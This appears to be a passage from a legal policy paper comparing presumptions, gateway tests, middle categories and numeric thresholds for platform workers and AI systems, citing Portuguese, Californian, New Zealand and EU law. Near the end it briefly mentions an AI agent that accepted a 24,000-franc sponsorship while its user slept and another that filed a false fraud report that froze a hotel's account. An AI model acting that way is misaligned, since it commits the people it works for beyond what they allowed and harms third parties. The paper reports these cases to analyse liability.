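Portugal has had a presumption of employment for platform work since May 2023. In a case about a Glovo courier, two courts found the listed indicators present but held that Glovo had rebutted the presumption. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in 2025, according to the EU agency Eurofound (2025). The court relied on the app's live tracking of couriers, its customer ratings and Glovo's power to deactivate accounts. *Employment contracts on digital platforms* (2025), by the law firm ECIJA, reports that five of the six statutory criteria were met. Three weeks later the Supreme Court sent an Uber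 Eats case back because essential facts were missing, including facts about the couriers' autonomy. ECIJA describes the lower courts as still divided. Judges must still weigh the evidence under the presumption, which settles who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

Companies can also have an intermediary take the employer's place. Portugal's ride-hailing law stopped drivers from working directly for platforms, and intermediary companies multiplied. Wolters Kluwer's *An employment presumption for platform work* finds it unclear how the presumption applies to these intermediaries. German food delivery has a similar problem with subcontractors, and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their riders directly. Bronowicka and Kocher's *Employees without Employers* (2026) supports the idea. The directive itself requires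 states to give intermediaries' workers the same protection, where appropriate by making both companies liable.

A legislature could create a presumption that hiring software's rating is the decision unless the employer proves that a person made it. This would put the burden of proof on the companies that hold the evidence, which rejected applicants such as the plaintiffs suing Workday struggle to obtain. The trigger would have to be something an applicant can show, such as the employer's use of a scoring tool. Requiring her to first prove how much the software influenced the decision would repeat the directive's mistake.

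Rebuttal would be the weak point, because one employer could produce tidy records of reviews that never happened, while a small employer whose recruiter did read everything might lose because its vendor's system kept no record of it.

### What AB 5 did in California

California's ABC test is a much stronger presumption because the hiring company must prove all three conditions. Jacobs, Lopezlira and Vázquez (2023), in *The vast majority of California's independent contractors are still covered*, estimated that the test applies to 67% of people whose main job is independent contracting. Another 25% are in occupations that are exempt if they meet strict criteria, and 8% are in occupations that are exempt altogether.

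The criteria for the middle group form another conjunctive test. The older multi-factor test applies to a hairdresser, for example, only if she sets her own rates and hours, takes payment directly, schedules her own clients and holds a business licence. The state was still adjusting the exemptions in October 2025, when the governor approved *AB 1514* (2025), which concerns manicurists and commercial fishers.

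Economists disagree about how AB 5 affected jobs. Researchers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University, compared affected occupations in California with the same occupations elsewhere. Self-employment fell by 10.5% on average and overall employment by 4.4%, according to SHRM, an association of personnel managers. Liya Palagashvili (2024), one of the researchers, called these results "robust statistical associations, not causal findings". The law took effect in January 2020, just before the pandemic, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the lockdowns.

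A later Mercatus Center study, *The Impact of ABC Tests on Labor Markets*, compared states that adopted an ABC test with states that did not, before and after adoption. Its preview of the results reports that self-employment fell by 6.43% and payroll employment by 4.73%. The study describes these effects as causal. It left out states that adopted the test around the financial crisis or the pandemic, which should exclude California.

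The fall in payroll jobs is surprising, since a company that can no longer use contractors might be expected to hire some of them. Heidi Shierholz, president of the Economic Policy Institute, objected that "There's just really no story where traditional employment would fall". *Study Finds that Outlawing Work Reduces Employment*, which quotes her, comes from CEI, an advocacy group that accepts the finding. A business that needs both kinds of worker might shrink when it loses one of them, but Palagashvili's team had not tested any mechanism. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that the test reduces contracting without a visible shift into employment.

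A strict presumption for AI vendors could have a similar effect. Some employers would accept the duties, and others would stop using the software, as one company did for its New York jobs.

### Gateway tests

A gateway test reverses the default of the ABC test. It sets a short list of conditions, and a company that meets all of them avoids the role without any weighing. Under California's Proposition 22, for example, app-based drivers are contractors if the company does not dictate their hours, does not require them to accept particular requests, and leaves them free to work for competitors and in other jobs. Gig companies spent $224 million on the measure, according to a CalMatters headline cited in GMSR's *California Supreme Court Watch*. The state's Supreme Court unanimously rejected one constitutional challenge in July 2024 but left another open, according to At the Lectern's *Supreme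 Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another* (2024).

In exchange, the companies must pay at least 120% of the local minimum wage, but only for time spent driving to a pick-up or carrying a passenger or order. A driver who spends more than a sixth of her shift waiting is therefore guaranteed less than the minimum wage over the whole shift. If the minimum is $15 and she is busy 60% of the time, she is guaranteed $10.80 an hour.

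*Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas* (Jacobs, Reich and colleagues, 2024) measured drivers' earnings over whole shifts, using 52,370 trips by 1,088 drivers in January 2022. The figures below are medians after expenses.

| Drivers | Hourly pay without tips | With tips |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers, Los Angeles and San Francisco Bay | $7.12 | $9.09 |
| Passengers, Boston, Chicago and Seattle | $10.64 | $12.94 |
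| Deliveries, Los Angeles and San Francisco Bay | $5.93 | $13.62 |
| Deliveries, Boston, Chicago and Seattle | $0.48 | $9.87 |

The guarantee seems to have helped delivery drivers. Of those at DoorDash, 66% received top-up payments under it, compared with 5% of Uber's passenger drivers. The drivers had all chosen to use an earnings-tracking app, so they may not be typical. The industry's campaign group, Protect Drivers and Services (2025), puts average earnings at $37.40 an hour in 2023. An hourly figure rises steeply if it leaves out waiting time and the cost of the car, so the two sides' estimates may differ partly because they count different hours.

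New Zealand adopted a broader gateway in 2026. In November 2025 its Supreme Court had held that four Uber drivers were employees, based on the real nature of the relationship. Parliament was already considering a bill to change the test, and passed it a few months later. A worker is now outside employment law if a written agreement calls her a contractor, she may work for others, she either need not be available at set times or may subcontract the work, the business cannot drop her for declining extra tasks, and she had a reasonable chance to take advice before signing. If any condition is not met, the old test applies.

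The Californian courier who picks her days, refuses routes and drives for a rival on Saturdays would probably pass New Zealand's gateway test if she had time to consult a lawyer, but under the ABC test she is an employee. None of New Zealand's conditions concerns who sets the price or tracks the van, the kinds of fact that decided the Portuguese case.

For an AI vendor, a gateway test might require that the contract call the software a tool, that customers be able to change its criteria and switch it off, and that a human approve every rejection. Its results would be easy to predict, but most vendors could pass it with a software update, even if no recruiter ever opened an applicant's file. California's definition of human involvement is already close to such a test.

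A legislature could instead choose conditions that protect applicants directly, such as a recent bias audit, logs that an applicant can obtain, and a minimum review time per file. Even a vendor that met these conditions only to escape a role would still be protecting applicants. However, the legislature would have to know beforehand which protections matter, and courts would lose the power to consider harms that the list missed.

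### Categories in the middle

British employment law has a category called "workers" between employees and the self-employed. Workers have agreed to do work personally for somebody who is not their client or customer. They are entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday but not to redundancy pay or protection against unfair dismissal. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were workers.

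Because of the category, the drivers did not have to prove full employment, but they still had to defend their October 2016 employment tribunal win until February 2021. Companies can also write contracts that keep people outside the category, as Deliveroo did with its substitution clause.

Italy's experience was worse. Since 1973 its law has recognised a category of workers who are formally self-employed but work continuously for one client, who coordinates what they do, and who do most of the work themselves. A pension reform in 1995 set their pension contributions at 10%, against about 32% for employees. Companies moved work that employees would have done into the cheaper category. In 2003 the legislature required each such contract to be tied to a specific project, and in 2015 it abolished the project contracts.

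Since 2016, Italy has applied employment rules to these workers when the client organises their work. *Addressing platform workers’ employment misclassification*, a study of enforcement in EU countries, describes this as a way to extend protection without reclassifying anyone. Italy's highest court applied this approach to Foodora's riders in 2020.

A middle category can empty the one above it. Suppose an employee's rights cost a company 30 a year, a contractor's cost nothing, and changing an employee's work enough to make her a genuine contractor would cost 35. The company keeps her as an employee. Now add a middle category whose rights cost 12, and suppose the company can move her into it by spending 10 on new contracts. It saves 18 and spends 10, so it moves her down. The category helps only people who would otherwise have been contractors.

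A middle category for AI would cover software that strongly influences a decision but leaves a person some say. An employer using it might have to tell applicants about it and explain the result, but would not have to let them opt out. In California this would probably add protection, since software with a qualified reviewer currently falls outside the rules entirely. The privacy agency's earlier draft partly moved towards such a category. In the EU it could reduce protection, because a score that lenders almost always follow already counts as a decision after the SCHUFA judgment, and a middle category would give lenders and scoring agencies an argument for lighter duties.

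### Numeric lines

A numerical threshold can replace much of the argument about where a category begins. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has extra duties if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users.

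The list in Annex XIII is itself a multi-factor test, so the Act uses a numerical threshold for the easy cases and a weighing of factors for models the threshold misses. This order is sensible if the Commission has the staff and the will to examine models below the threshold. A company whose model is just under 10²⁵ also can't be sure how it will be classified, so it has less reason to stop there.

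The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use another numerical threshold to decide a company's role. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. This test is simple to apply for a company that keeps records of its computing. The logistics company in Hamburg falls far below the threshold because it only typed instructions into an agent and used no training compute.

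Sharp thresholds lead people and firms to stay on the side that costs them less, which economists call bunching. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and firms cluster just below that size, as the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016. Proposition 22 also uses thresholds, for drivers' health subsidies. A driver with 25 busy hours a week for one company can claim 82% of an average basic health premium, and one with 15 hours can claim 42%. Hours for different companies are not combined, so a driver who works 14 hours for each of two companies gets nothing. In several surveys, about 10% of drivers had received the subsidy.

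For a modified model, bunching could mean stopping training at 32% of the original compute or splitting the work among several companies. The one-third threshold also rises with the original model's training compute. A company that uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to modify a model trained with 10²⁶ stays below the threshold, even though it has used three times the compute that triggers the presumption for a new model.

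Compute is also an imperfect proxy for what the law is meant to regulate. A developer can remove much of a model's safety training with a small set of examples and a tiny fraction of the original compute. The compute needed for a given capability also falls as methods improve. If it fell threefold each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations would need about 10²⁴ two years later and would fall below the 10²⁵ threshold with the same abilities. The Commission can amend the threshold without new legislation, but someone still has to notice that it is out of date.

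### Duties that do not wait for a role

The Platform Work Directive also takes another approach, which has had less attention than its presumption. Its rules on algorithmic management protect everyone who works through a platform, whether employee or contractor. A platform may not process data on workers' emotional state or their private conversations. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. The directive also requires that the staff who oversee the automated systems have the training and authority to overrule them, and it protects those staff from dismissal for doing so. California's rules on human involvement do not give reviewers this protection.

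Data protection law already works in a similar way, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers drivers whatever their employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The three Philadelphia drivers spent ten years in court trying to be recognised as Uber's employees and ended without an appeals ruling on the question.

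The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Attribution does not depend on whether the software was a legal agent or how closely anyone supervised it. However, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

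Under such a law, Sebastian Heyneman would be bound by the 24,000-franc sponsorship that his AI agent accepted while he slept, unless he could not reasonably have foreseen the promise and the organisers ought to have realised this. Applying that exception still requires a judgement about circumstances, but a much smaller one than deciding the agent's role. The model law has effect only where a state enacts it. It governs dealings between parties to a contract, so it would not help the hotel whose account was frozen after an agent's false fraud report.

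The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Its strict liability for defective software does not depend on how closely customers supervise the system.

Liability under the directive still depends on who the manufacturer is, so it still raises questions about roles. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is treated as the manufacturer, much as under the AI Act. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, liability can pass to an importer, an authorised representative or a company that handles storage and delivery. The directive also covers only certain kinds of loss, so a job applicant wrongly rejected by software has no claim under it for missing out on the job.

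Strict liability for deployers would fill more of these gaps, and *Law at the Speed of AI* treats it as an open question. The paper argues that a company should not be able to call an agent's behaviour unforeseeable, since published incidents have made this kind of harm familiar even if nobody could predict the particular mistake. It also warns that strict liability could discourage the use of AI unless companies have a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Its solution is to register each AI system under a legal person who answers for it. A victim would then know whom to sue, but an unregistered agent could still do harm, and the paper lists participants outside its framework among the scheme's limits.

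### When a rule repays its cost

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), a well-known work in the economics of law, compares the costs of rules and standards. A legislature writing a rule pays to work out in advance what the law requires. Under a standard, such as "take reasonable care" or a totality test, judges and lawyers work it out afterwards, case by case. A rule is drafted once but saves money each time somebody applies it, so rules suit frequent and similar conduct. Standards suit rare or varied conduct, because a legislature writing rules for it would pay to resolve situations that never occur.

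Suppose a rule on AI hiring tools costs €2 million to research and draft. Each dispute costs €40,000 to resolve under a standard and €5,000 under the rule. The rule pays for itself after 58 disputes, which takes almost three years at 20 disputes a year. If the technology changes so much within two years that the rule no longer fits, the legislature has lost money.

Kaplow also counts the cost of legal advice for companies that never go to court. If the rule saves 1,000 employers €1,000 each in legal fees every year, it repays its cost in about 14 months. Frequency here means how often anyone has to work out what the law requires, so a practice can be frequent long before courts have issued many judgments on it.

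AI deployments are frequent and change quickly, and they vary a great deal in some respects but not in others. Nannini and colleagues list agents that rank job applicants, process refunds, release software and trigger payments. Most share the same basic design, a language model that uses tools, but different laws apply to them. The AI Act defines an AI system by what it does so that legislators don't have to keep updating the definition. This flexibility leaves companies uncertain, since the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

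Kaplow's case for standards fits the arrangements behind an AI agent, which differ between customers and can change with an update. These include who set the criteria, how closely anyone supervised the work and which company could have stopped it. A detailed rule about them would quickly become outdated, and vendors could adjust their settings to suit it.

The acts are much more uniform. An agent that rejects an applicant, signs a contract or makes a payment does something the law already covers, and may do it thousands of times a day. The consequences for the person on the other side are much the same whichever model or settings produced them. Rules can therefore require, fairly precisely, that a company give reasons for a rejection, keep a log or honour a purchase, without mentioning control. A standard would still have to govern how the vendor and the deployer share the loss when the company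 breaches one of those duties, but the applicant or seller would not have to wait for that to be settled.
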